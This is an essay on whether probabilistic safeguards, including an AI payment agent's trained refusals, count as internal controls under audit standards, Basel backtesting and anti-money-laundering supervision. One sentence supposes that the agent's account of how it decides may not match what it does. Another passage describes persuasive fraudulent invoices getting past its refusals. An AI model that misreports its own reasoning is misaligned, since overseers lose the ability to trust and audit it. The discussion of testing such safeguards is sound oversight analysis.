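# Can a safeguard that works only statistically count as a control? Audit standards, regulators and AI alignment

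## What a control is, and two meanings of "probabilistic"

An internal control is a policy, procedure or mechanism that an organisation uses to prevent or detect a specified kind of failure. Examples include a second signature on a large cheque, a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement, and software that rejects an invoice with a duplicate number. Companies, banks and drug makers have to show auditors and regulators that such controls exist and work, because investors, depositors and patients cannot check for themselves.

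A probabilistic control is a safeguard that its owner expects to stop most, but not all, of the failures it targets. Nobody can tell beforehand which ones it will miss. Examples include fraud-scoring models, medical screening tests and AI models trained to refuse certain requests. Auditors and regulators disagree about whether such safeguards count as controls.

### Who sets the rules

The standard definition of internal control in the United States comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO defines internal control as a process, carried out by an organisation's board, management and staff, "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO cannot compel anyone to adopt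 its framework. Its influence comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which requires the management of a listed company to assess its financial-reporting controls against a recognised framework.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of those companies. Under its *AS 2201*, an outside auditor gives an opinion on the company's financial-reporting controls and must use the same framework that management used.

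The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) oversees a different kind of report. Under its *System and Organization Controls* (SOC) programme, accountants examine companies that do work for other companies, such as payroll processors and cloud hosts, so that customers can judge the risks of outsourcing. Technology vendors are most often asked for the SOC 2 report, which covers security and related matters. In a "type 2" SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on both the design and the operation of the controls, as in the specimen on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page.

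The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise US banks. Their joint guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), covers the statistical models that banks use in lending and risk management. The agencies excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) because they considered it too new and too changeable. *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026) announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use generative AI.

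The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. This includes devices that contain AI software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A device has to provide "a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" (quoted in Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Auditors also use the term "reasonable assurance", but they apply it to a company's processes and to their own conclusions rather than to a product.

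### The auditor's vocabulary

Auditors of US listed companies take their basic terms from Appendix A of AS 2201. Suppose a company that pays suppliers wants every payment to go to a payee its purchasing department has approved. That is a control objective, the specific target against which an auditor judges whether a control is effective. It falls within financial reporting because the PCAOB lists, as one purpose of internal control, reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised.

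A preventive control stops an error or fraud from happening, while a detective control finds one that has already happened. A clerk who compares a payee with the approved list before releasing the money performs a preventive control. An accountant who compares last month's payments with the same list performs a detective one. COSO adds that a detective control has to find the event before "the ultimate objective has concluded". A month-end review may therefore come early enough to correct the accounts but too late to get the money back, so whether it is a good control depends on which of those objectives the company had in mind.

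Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that an objective is met. COSO does not promise a guarantee because people misjudge, systems break down, managers override the rules and employees collude. In auditing, the term also describes the auditor's own confidence in the opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out an auditor's general responsibilities, describes this as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". An auditor can therefore be highly confident that a control works imperfectly. Neither COSO nor the PCAOB attaches a percentage to the term.

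Auditors test a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if people with the right authority and competence operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether it did operate as designed. If the company's procedure lets payments below $1,000 skip the comparison with the list, the design is at fault, because the procedure cannot meet an objective that covers every payment even if the clerk follows it exactly. If the procedure covers every payment but nobody carried it out in the week the clerk was on holiday, the control failed in operation.

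Auditors test a control by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again themselves. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and does not accept questioning alone.

A deviation is an occasion when a control did not operate as prescribed, whether or not this caused harm. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, gives the example of a payment that has no evidence of the required approval but may still be properly authorised and correctly recorded. A control can have some deviations and still count as effective.

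A deficiency is more serious because it concerns the control as a whole. Under AS 2201, a deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The most serious kind is a material weakness, which is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of the accounts will go uncaught. "Material" means, roughly, large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting.

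A company can't describe its financial-reporting controls as effective if they have even one material weakness. A material weakness can exist even when the accounts are entirely correct, because the auditor judges what misstatements the controls could let through. Here too, the PCAOB lets the auditor decide that a misstatement is reasonably possible without putting a probability on it. The auditor must also consider compensating controls, which limit the damage when another control fails. These help only if they are precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material.

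### Variable output and known error

People who call an AI system "probabilistic" may mean either of two things, and their arguments about controls can go wrong when they switch between them.

They may mean that the system has variable output, so it can answer differently when given identical inputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, usually work this way. The model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new fragment added. One different draw early in the answer can change the rest of it. The Bipartisan Policy Center includes this property in its definition of generative AI, writing that outputs "can vary".

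Or they may mean that the system is wrong on a known share of cases. This can be true even of a system with no randomness. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier to detect fractures in X-rays and then makes no further changes to it. The classifier always gives the same answer for the same X-ray, so if it gets one wrong, running it again will repeat the mistake. Tests on X-rays with known diagnoses may still show that it misses some share of fractures. The chance comes from not knowing which X-rays will arrive.

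Either property can occur without the other.

| | Meets its objective on every case | Wrong on a known share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Same output for identical inputs** | Fixed rule that blocks any payee missing from a list | Frozen image classifier that misses some fractures |
| **Output may vary for identical inputs** | Sampled language model that words a routine notice, where any phrasing will do | Human reviewer who may judge the same invoice differently on two days, and overlooks some bad ones |

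The language model's place in the table depends on its task. When it only words a notice, the variation is harmless. When it decides whether to release a payment, it belongs with the human reviewer in the bottom right-hand corner, because both its answers and its mistakes can vary. Variation is not always a flaw, since auditors themselves select items at random to get a representative sample, and two random selections from the same ledger will differ without either being wrong.

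The fixed rule is also fallible, because it depends on its list. It blocks every payee who is missing from the list, but if a dishonest employee has added an accomplice, it will pass every payment to the accomplice. The PCAOB makes the same point about an automated interest calculation, which depends on the integrity of the table of rates it uses.

COSO's guidance on generative AI uses both meanings. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) lists "GenAI is probabilistic, not deterministic" first among the technology's basic characteristics, and later describes its outputs as "probabilistic and can be confidently wrong". Most generative AI has both properties, but describing them together blurs what a company should do about each. The guidance recommends treating outputs as claims that need validation. This addresses error, and would be equally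 sound for the frozen X-ray classifier, whose output never varies. A company could also set the software to take the most probable fragment every time instead of drawing at random, which would remove most of the variation but might leave all of the errors.

Bank supervisors use roughly the second property to decide what counts as a model. The Federal Reserve guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A credit-scoring formula that returns the same score for the same applicant on every run is still a model under that definition, and some of the borrowers it rates as safe will default.

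### An AI agent that pays suppliers

Here, model-level alignment means an AI model's trained tendency to act as intended and refuse what it should refuse, without an outside mechanism forcing it to. This tendency lies in the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. No line of code contains the refusal, and an auditor who opened the parameter file would find no rule to read.

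Suppose now that the company hands its payments to an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act. A request arrives as an invoice or a message from a colleague. The agent reads it, works out whom to pay and how much, checks the list of approved payees, and either instructs the bank to pay or declines and refers the request to a person. It handles 200,000 requests a year. Of these, 400 would send money to an unapproved payee, some because of honest mistakes and others because of attempted fraud. Developers have trained the agent to refuse such requests.

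The safeguard matters only for those 400 requests. An agent that never refused anything would handle the other 199,600 just as well. The relevant figure is therefore the failure rate on demand, which is the share of the 400 that the agent pays anyway. Measuring errors per payment processed would make almost any agent look safe.

The company could instead put a rule-based gate between the agent and the bank. This is ordinary software that compares the payee's account with the approved list and blocks the payment if there is no match, whatever the agent proposes. The gate does not read the invoice, so a persuasive invoice has no effect on it. Emett advises companies to ask first whether generative AI is the right tool, because deterministic automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky. Deterministic automation is clearly better on both counts for comparing a payee with a list.

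However, much of what a company wants refused cannot be reduced to a list. An approved supplier may bill for work it never did, and an urgent message that appears to be from the finance director may come from somebody else. A gate against those would need a rule that nobody knows how to write in full, so the company has to rely on judgement, whether a person's or a model's. The payee list is a convenient test case because both safeguards can serve the same objective, so they can be compared directly.

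The audit terms fit the trained refusal less easily than they fit the gate or the clerk. A clerk who forgets to consult the list has departed from the procedure, and an auditor records a deviation. But when the agent pays one of the 400, the model is still running as its developers built it, through the same process that produced the refusals. An auditor could still record a deviation, because the company prescribed a refusal and did not get one. The auditor could also find fault with the design, since under AS 2201 a control is deficient in design if it would miss its objective even when it operates as designed.

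Much then depends on how the company has worded the objective. If the objective is that no unapproved payee ever receives money, a safeguard expected to fail occasionally falls short before testing begins. The objective may instead be reasonable assurance that such payments are stopped, which is the form the PCAOB's definition of a control objective generally takes. In that case the design may pass, and the auditor has to ask how often the agent fails.

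## The case for yes: audit standards let a control fail sometimes

The PCAOB writes in a note to paragraph 48 of AS 2201 that a control does not always have to "operate without any deviation" for an auditor to call it effective. Most of the case for counting probabilistic safeguards as controls can rest on that sentence. Auditors already accept controls that depend on clerks who sometimes forget to check the approved list. On this view, they can also accept a trained model that sometimes pays when it should refuse, as long as it fails rarely enough.

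### Why the standard allows for failure

The PCAOB explains in the same note that no single control has to be perfect, because internal control as a whole cannot provide absolute assurance. Elsewhere in AS 2201, it lists much the same human weaknesses as COSO, including lapses of judgement and collusion. It calls them "known features of the financial reporting process" and says a company can reduce the risk they create but not eliminate it. Every auditor's report on internal control must warn readers that controls may not prevent or detect misstatements.

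By this reasoning, people who check payments by hand are a probabilistic control. The company in the example could employ clerks instead of the AI agent and have them compare all 200,000 payees with the approved list. It would know that the clerks would miss some mismatches, but it couldn't tell which. No auditor would conclude from this alone that the company has no control over its payments.

It is harder to say whether a failure the company expects is a fault in the control's design. A clerk who makes a mistake has departed from a sound procedure, whereas the agent can fail while running exactly as its developers built it. Many controls that depend on human judgement can also fail when carried out as designed. A manager who checks invoices to catch billing for work that was never done can follow the whole procedure and still believe a good forgery. The PCAOB does not exclude such controls,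 but it lists a control's complexity and the significance of the judgements involved among the reasons for an auditor to collect more evidence.

Auditors choose which controls to test by asking whether each one addresses the risk of a misstatement, whatever the company calls it. The PCAOB had labels such as "preventive" and "detective" in mind, but the principle would also cover "probabilistic".

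The note to paragraph 48 covers any individual control, without separating people from software, and the reason behind it holds for both. An opponent can still argue that the standard's allowances for failure are meant for people. The PCAOB introduces its list of weaknesses by describing internal control as a process that involves "human diligence and compliance". It generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones, and it lets auditors test them less in later years. It also adopted AS 2201 in 2007, long before any company could have used a language model to handle its payments.

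### How an auditor tests a control

Suppose the clerks initial each invoice after comparing the payee with the list. Under AS 2201, how much evidence the auditor collects when testing this control depends on the risk that it does not work and the risk that a material weakness would result if it did not. The auditor therefore needs more evidence if the payments are large, the account has a history of errors, the volume of payments has jumped or experienced clerks have left. The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than that it is.

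The auditor usually begins with inquiry, asking the clerks how they make the comparison and what they do when a payee is missing. The answers may reveal a misunderstanding, but they are only the clerks' own account. Observation, which means watching the clerks at work, gives stronger evidence, but it covers only the hours when the auditor is in the room, and people may take more care when watched.

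The auditor can cover the rest of the year by inspection, pulling old invoices from the files and looking for the initials. But a clerk can initial an invoice without looking at the list. In re-performance, the strongest test, the auditor compares the payees on the same invoices with the list again. An initialled invoice with an unapproved payee is direct evidence that the check failed.

The PCAOB also gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period, and to tests close to the date on which management reports on its controls. If the auditor tests the clerks in September for a report dated December, the auditor needs some further evidence about the last three months. The auditor should also vary the tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

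Most of this would work for the AI agent. The auditor could inspect its logs and repeat the comparison for payments it had made, using the same list. Re-performance works the same way whether a person or a model made the original decision, because the auditor only needs to know what the right decision was. Inquiry would work less well, since the agent's explanation of how it decides may not match what it does, but auditors can't rely on inquiry alone for clerks either.

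### How many failures an auditor accepts

No auditor will repeat 200,000 comparisons, so auditors take a sample. In AS 2315, the sampling standard, the PCAOB openly accepts some uncertainty, reasoning that examining everything would usually cost more than it is worth to avoid an occasional wrong conclusion. The standard has applied in substance to audits of periods ending on or after 25 June 1983.

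To choose the sample size, the auditor considers the tolerable deviation rate (the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned), the deviation rate the auditor expects, and the acceptable risk of "assessing control risk too low". Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will miss a material misstatement, so an auditor who assesses it too low has trusted a control that works worse than the sample suggested. For auditors who prefer to put a number on the risk of this mistake, the PCAOB suggests allowing 5% to 10%, which auditors also express as 95% or 90% confidence. The opposite mistake, distrusting a good control, mainly wastes time, because the auditor responds by doing more work elsewhere.

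The PCAOB gives examples of tolerable rates but does not set one. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control, and has no other tests of it, might tolerate a deviation rate of 5% or less. An auditor who plans to rely on it less, or who has also watched the staff at work, might tolerate 10% or more. In one worked example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items. The auditor can rely on the control if there are no deviations, but if there are two or more, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is too high. The example does not cover exactly one deviation, which leaves that case to the auditor's judgement.

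The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, is more specific. Its *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025) lists how many deviations are acceptable, at 90% confidence, for different sample sizes.

| Items in the sample | Deviations allowed at a 5% tolerable rate | Deviations allowed at a 10% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |
| 132 | 3 | 8 |
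| 158 | 4 | 10 |

An auditor who examines 158 payments can therefore find four on which the control did not operate and still conclude that it is effective. If the number of deviations exceeds the limit in the 5% column but not the one in the 10% column, an auditor who had planned to treat control risk as low may reassess it as moderate. If it exceeds both limits, GAO requires the auditor to treat the control as ineffective and the risk as high.

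This method allows for expected failure, which is its most useful feature for the argument about AI. GAO lets an auditor who expects some deviations start with a larger sample, and the PCAOB treats the likely deviation rate as an ordinary consideration in planning. A company can therefore admit that its safeguard fails 2% of the time without disqualifying the safeguard, though the auditor then has a reason to test more items.

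A 5% tolerance would let the clerks skip the comparison on 10,000 of the 200,000 payments in a year. Most of those payments would have gone to approved payees anyway. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to expect fewer misstatements than deviations. If the clerks skipped checks regardless of who was on the invoice, they would miss about 20 of the 400 bad requests. An agent that refused 95% of the bad requests would also let about 20 through.

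However, an auditor could not test the clerks and the agent in the same way. A random sample of 60 payments has only about one chance in nine of including any of the 400 bad requests. That is acceptable for the clerks, because they have to make the same comparison for every invoice, and their initials on an ordinary invoice are evidence that they made it. But when the agent correctly pays an approved supplier, the auditor learns very little about whether it would have refused an unapproved one. To use these tables for the agent's refusals, the auditor would have to sample from requests that the agent should refuse. The tolerable rate would then be a limit on the failure rate on demand.

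Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, the auditor considers why each deviation happened as well as how many there were. A deliberate deviation ordinarily calls for a broader response than a careless one. If the company has lost the paperwork for an item and the auditor can't test it another way, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation.

### What the large audit firms do

The standards leave so much to judgement that audit firms have to set their own figures. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the four largest accounting firms and two other international ones, putting open-ended questions to the leading sampling expert in each firm's national office. Three firms used statistical methods to test controls. The other three used non-statistical methods but had designed their guidance to produce similar sample sizes.

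Of the five firms that gave numbers, two used a tolerable deviation rate of 10%, and the others gave ranges of 6% to 9.5%, 6% to 10%, and 5% to 10%. Four worked at 90% confidence or at 90% to 95%. Christensen and colleagues considered this consistent with the high assurance needed for an integrated audit, which covers both the accounts and the controls over them. The fifth firm gave a range of 60% to 90%, and the researchers suggested that its lower figures could be for audits of the accounts alone. Firms typically planned on finding no deviations. The researchers used these figures and the AICPA's tables to calculate that samples would range from 22 items, for a 10% tolerable rate at 90% confidence, to 59, for a 5% rate at 95%.

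So in 2015 large firms were willing to rely on controls that, judging by their samples, might fail almost one time in ten, which supports the case for yes. But the firms planned for zero deviations, so they did not normally test controls that they expected to fail. They tolerated the rate because a small sample can't rule it out, which doesn't mean they considered one failure in ten satisfactory.

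When the firms found a deviation, they could test more items, test another control that covered the same risk, or conclude that the control was ineffective and do more work on the accounts. Two firms told Christensen and colleagues that a team could double the sample and accept the control if it found no further deviations. Another firm typically didn't do this because it expected to find more deviations.

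Doubling the sample gives a weak control a second chance to pass. Suppose a control fails 10% of the time and a team starts by testing 22 items. If the team accepts only a clean sample, the control has about a 10% chance of passing. If the team also accepts it after one deviation followed by 22 clean items, the chance rises to about 12%. The difference is small, but it grows if teams keep extending their samples until the control passes. GAO considers it generally inappropriate to expand a sample of this kind unless the auditor planned to do so in advance.

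The survey is now more than a decade old. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which covers guidance in use at seven large firms from December 2021 onwards. Most of the firms still planned for zero deviations. For a control that operates many times a day, their samples ranged from 10 to 60 items, with the extremes kept for unusual cases. At 90% confidence, ten items without a deviation rule out only a deviation rate above about 21%. The firms used samples that small when they needed little assurance from the control and thought it unlikely to fail.

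Two of the seven firms let their teams design a test that allows for one deviation, which raises the sample from 25 items to 40. The others had no standard sample size for this and expected teams to consult a sampling expert. This is the closest match in either review to a control that the auditor expects to fail sometimes. Firms evidently can test such a control, but most treat it as an exception.

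The FRC also found that one firm did not base its control samples on a statistical model. Some others at first struggled to explain how they had derived their methods from one, often because the work was decades old. An auditor's tolerance for failure may therefore be partly a matter of habit. Neither review measured how often controls failed, so the figures show only how much failure auditors would accept.

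Software may change some of this. A Federal Register notice (2024) about the PCAOB's rules reported that some auditors were expanding their use of tools that analyse electronic records. But the firms in the UK review expected to keep testing controls extensively, and the FRC thought sampling might remain the most efficient way to do it.

### A clean record does not prove that a control works

Under AS 2201, the auditor has to test a control directly and cannot conclude that it is effective just because tests of the accounts found no misstatements. So it would not be enough for the company to show that its agent had run for a year and nobody had found a payment to an unapproved payee. There may have been few bad requests that year, another control may have stopped them, or the tests may have missed the errors.

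Under the PCAOB's rule, misstatements that the auditor finds may change the auditor's view of the controls. Finding none can affect how much testing a control needs but cannot replace that testing. The agent's year without known errors might therefore somewhat reduce the testing it needs.

The severity of a deficiency likewise depends on how large a misstatement the controls could let through and how likely that is, whether or not one has occurred. Suppose the agent let 20 bad payments through last year, each for a few hundred dollars, but it can release up to $10 million at a time. If a $5 million error would be material, the company cannot show that the deficiency is minor by adding up last year's losses.

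This rule matters a great deal for any safeguard with a known failure rate. If 400 bad requests arrive in a year and the agent fails on 5% of them, some will almost certainly get past it. The auditor then has to judge whether any other control would catch those payments and how large they could be, given the amounts exposed to the deficiency and the volume of activity. The PCAOB also has auditors consider deficiencies together, since several small ones that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness.

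### One control among several

The 5% tolerance is part of a system with other protections. An auditor of a listed company gives an opinion on internal control as a whole and, as the PCAOB points out, does not need enough evidence for an opinion on each control. However good the controls look, the auditor must also test the figures directly, through "substantive procedures", in every part of the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible.

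GAO says 90% confidence is generally enough when testing controls by sampling, because the auditor generally gets further assurance from other tests. For an overall assurance of 95%, GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) sets a minimum of 95% from substantive tests when the risk of material misstatement is high, 86% when it is moderate and 63% when it is low. The auditor therefore still has to do substantive tests even when the controls have passed and the risk is low.

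In an appendix to AS 2315, the PCAOB shows how the layers combine, using a simple model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, the chance that a misstatement too large to tolerate remains undetected after the audit. IR is inherent risk, the chance that such a misstatement would arise without controls. CR is control risk, the chance that the controls would miss it. AP is the chance that broader checks, such as comparing this year's spending with last year's, would also miss it. TD is the risk the auditor can accept that tests of individual transactions will miss it too.

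Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%. Suppose also that the controls would stop such a misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50%, and that the broader checks would miss it 30% of the time. Then TD is 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. If the company had no useful controls, control risk would be 100%, TD would fall to about 17%, and the auditor would need to test a larger sample of transactions. So a control that works only half the time still reduces the amount of testing. The PCAOB assumes that no control is completely effective, and the lowest control risk in its table of examples is 10%.

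This is probably the best evidence in the audit standards for treating an imperfect safeguard as a control, since it gives partial reliability a definite value. But how reliable the control must be depends on the other checks. Without broader checks or tests of transactions, AP and TD would both be 100%, and control risk could be no higher than 5%, so the control would have to stop at least 95% of large misstatements by itself. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, meaning that a misstatement that gets past the controls is no more likely than any other to get past the auditor. The PCAOB offers the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula.

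The auditor's tests also can't replace the company's own safeguards. The PCAOB states that these tests are not part of the company's internal control, and like a month-end review, they usually come too late to stop a payment. A failure rate low enough for reliable accounts may still be too high for someone trying to avoid losing money.

In a footnote to AS 2315, the PCAOB cautions auditors that risk levels used for sampling in other fields may not suit an audit, because an audit draws on many interrelated tests and sources of evidence. For the same reason, the auditor's 5% may not suit a company whose AI agent makes payments that nobody checks afterwards.

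## Statistical safeguards that bank supervisors accept

Auditing standards let a control fail sometimes but leave the acceptable failure rate to the auditor's judgement. Bank supervisors have fixed that rate in advance for one kind of safeguard. A bank may use its own statistical model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses, as long as losses exceed the model's forecast on only about one day in a hundred. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. If losses exceed the forecast too often, the bank has to hold more capital.

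The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, set out the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee's standards bind a bank only when the bank's national authority adopts them. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, part of the rulebook of the Saudi Central Bank (SAMA), repeats the Committee's reasoning almost word for word. US agencies were still asking for comment on new capital rules in March 2026, according to the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026).

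### A forecast that should fail one day in a hundred

The forecast is called value at risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99% level, the bank has an estimated 1% chance of losing more than $10 million by the next day. Backtesting means comparing these forecasts with the bank's actual gains and losses.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from 1 January 2023, a bank compares its loss with its VaR for each of the past 250 trading days, or about a year. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce an average of 250 × 1% = 2.5 exceptions a year, so two or three exceptions give a supervisor no reason to think anything is wrong.

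The bank has to count the exceptions in two ways. It compares the VaR with the day's actual profit or loss, and also with the profit or loss it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Both figures leave out fees and commissions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why both counts are used. Actual results include trades made during the day, which can cause losses that the model wasn't designed to predict, so unchanged positions give a cleaner test of the calculation. But actual results can show that a correctly calculated VaR still fails to capture how much the bank's trading results vary. The higher count applies. If the bank can't produce one of the figures for a particular day, that day counts as an exception, much as an auditor ordinarily counts missing paperwork as a deviation.

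The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, amber (originally yellow) or red zone and determines the multiplier that the supervisor applies to the capital requirement from the bank's models.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

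If the models produce a figure of $100 million, and leaving aside the other parts of the calculation, a bank with four exceptions would hold $150 million, one with five would hold $170 million, and one with ten would hold $200 million. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The bank must document and explain every exception, even in the green zone.

### Why the Basel Committee has no single pass mark

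Over a single year, chance can make an accurate model look poor or a poor model look accurate. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exception, they would reject an accurate model 91.9% of the time. If they rejected only models with seven or more, they would have a 37.5% chance of accepting a model that fails on 3% of days. The Basel Committee found no cut-off that made both mistakes unlikely, so it created a middle zone in which the bank can give the supervisor more information about its model.

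The table below, calculated from the Committee's probabilities, gives the chance that a model will land in each zone in a given year.

| How often losses really exceed the VaR | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 2% of days | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% of days | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% of days | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% of days | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

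The test is good at catching very poor models, but a model that fails on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, has a 44% chance of a green result. The Committee's statement that accepting green results brings "only a small chance" of accepting an inaccurate model is true only of the worse models in the table. Repeating the test helps. If each year's result were independent, the model that fails on 2% of days would have less than a 9% chance of being green three years in a row.

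The Committee chose the multipliers to bring a weak model up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If trading results followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days would be about 1.13 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days. Multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives 1.70, the multiplier for five exceptions.

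Real trading losses often have "fat tails", meaning extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies. The Committee says this concern was important when it chose the increases. But the bell-curve calculation comes within about 0.02 of every multiplier in the amber and red zones, so any allowance for fat tails must be small.

The extra capital works like a compensating control. The bank can keep using a model that fails too often because it has set aside more money for the model's mistakes. But backtesting counts how often losses exceed the VaR, not by how much. If the VaR is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $50 million each count as one exception. The capital figure that the supervisor multiplies does reflect the size of losses, because it is based on expected shortfall, a related measure of the average loss in the worst cases.

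Supervisors also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year must calculate its capital with the Committee's standard formula instead of the bank's model. Even a desk with few exceptions must use the standard formula if the daily profits and losses in its risk model do not track those from the bank's own pricing systems closely enough, for example if the correlation between the two falls below 0.7.

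This is the clearest case of a regulator accepting a safeguard that it knows will be wrong some of the time. The Committee states the error rate beforehand, has the bank check it against outcomes, and makes the bank hold more capital if its model exceeds the rate by too much. However, a VaR model protects a bank from holding too little capital rather than blocking individual actions, and one bad forecast does not by itself defeat that objective. If a safeguard fails to stop an AI agent from paying a fraudster, that single failure loses the money. The Basel test also depends on the bank learning every day whether its forecast held, and many safeguards can't be checked that way.

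### Money laundering, where many failures stay hidden

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and large banks use software to look for them. When the software raises an alert, an investigator decides whether to file a report. Banks and supervisors know that the software misses some launderers and flags many honest customers.

Some customers split up cash deposits to avoid the report that a US bank must file on any cash transaction above $10,000, a practice called "structuring". To detect it, a bank might raise an alert when someone deposits more than $25,000 in a month in amounts each below $10,000. To choose the threshold, analysts can run the rule on past transactions at several settings and have investigators review a sample of the alerts. If alerts for totals between $25,000 and $30,000 almost never lead to a report of suspicious activity, the bank has a reason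 to raise the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more launderers, but investigators would spend more time on innocent customers.

The bank can look for missed cases by sampling from just below the threshold. Suppose 4,000 customers deposited between $20,000 and $25,000 in at least one month of the year without causing an alert. Investigators review 200 of them as if the software had flagged them, and find six they would have reported. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 120 missed cases in this range and gives the bank a reason to lower the threshold.

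But the bank still doesn't know its failure rate on demand. The sample doesn't cover launderers who deposit much smaller sums or use a method the bank has no rule for. Investigators also judge only whether a transaction looks suspicious, and may never learn whether it involved a crime.

Supervisors therefore look mostly at how the bank runs the system. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US banking agencies coordinate their work, publishes a manual for examiners who review a bank's defences against money laundering. Examiners check whether the thresholds suit the bank's customers and products, whether someone independent has tested the software, and who can change its settings. If a bank followed a sound process and decided not to report a transaction, examiners should not criticise that decision unless the failure to report was significant or there is evidence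 of bad faith. The council thus openly tolerates some mistakes, but it has not set a numerical limit.

The case against U.S. Bank involved this kind of below-threshold testing. In February 2018, US authorities, including the Department of Justice and the OCC, announced penalties totalling $613 million against the bank and its parent company. According to the prosecutors, the bank had limited the number of alerts based on how many investigators it had. Its employees tested transactions below the cut-offs and concluded in November 2011 that 30% to 80% of those reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank then stopped the tests but kept the limits.

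The authorities also faulted the bank for failing to report suspicious transactions. Every bank's software misses some cases, but this one was so serious because the bank knew it was missing a great many, chose its limits to save on staff, and stopped collecting the evidence. A company that measures how often its AI agent fails could end up in the same position if it ignores the results.

### What the US guidance on models asks of a bank

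On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance on model risk from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement about models that banks use to comply with money-laundering law. The same day, the OCC withdrew its own versions of both, along with its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

It isn't obvious whether the new guidance covers a bank's monitoring software. Under the agencies' definition, rule-based software is not a model unless some theory lies behind its "design or use". A simple rule that flags deposits above $25,000 is probably not a model, while a program that scores customers by their statistical resemblance to known launderers is. A simple rule whose threshold analysts chose by statistical methods could arguably be either. All three can miss launderers, but the definition depends on the method behind the software rather than on how often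 it is wrong.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends mainly on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much the model affects the bank's business decisions) and purpose (how important its task is). A model generally counts as riskier if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to keep track of it and watch for changes that would make it more material.

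Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. The agencies divide it into three parts. For conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data. For outcomes analysis, it compares the model's predictions with what happened, as in backtesting. For ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. The people who challenge the model should be expert, independent enough to be objective, and influential enough in the bank to get it changed.

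Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need prevents this, the agencies suggest precautions such as limiting the model's use or watching its performance more closely. They also accept that a serious risk of error can remain after rigorous validation, and advise a model's users to supplement its output with other information.

This guidance is a looser version of the Basel approach. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, and when results fall outside them, it considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. No capital charge follows automatically. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

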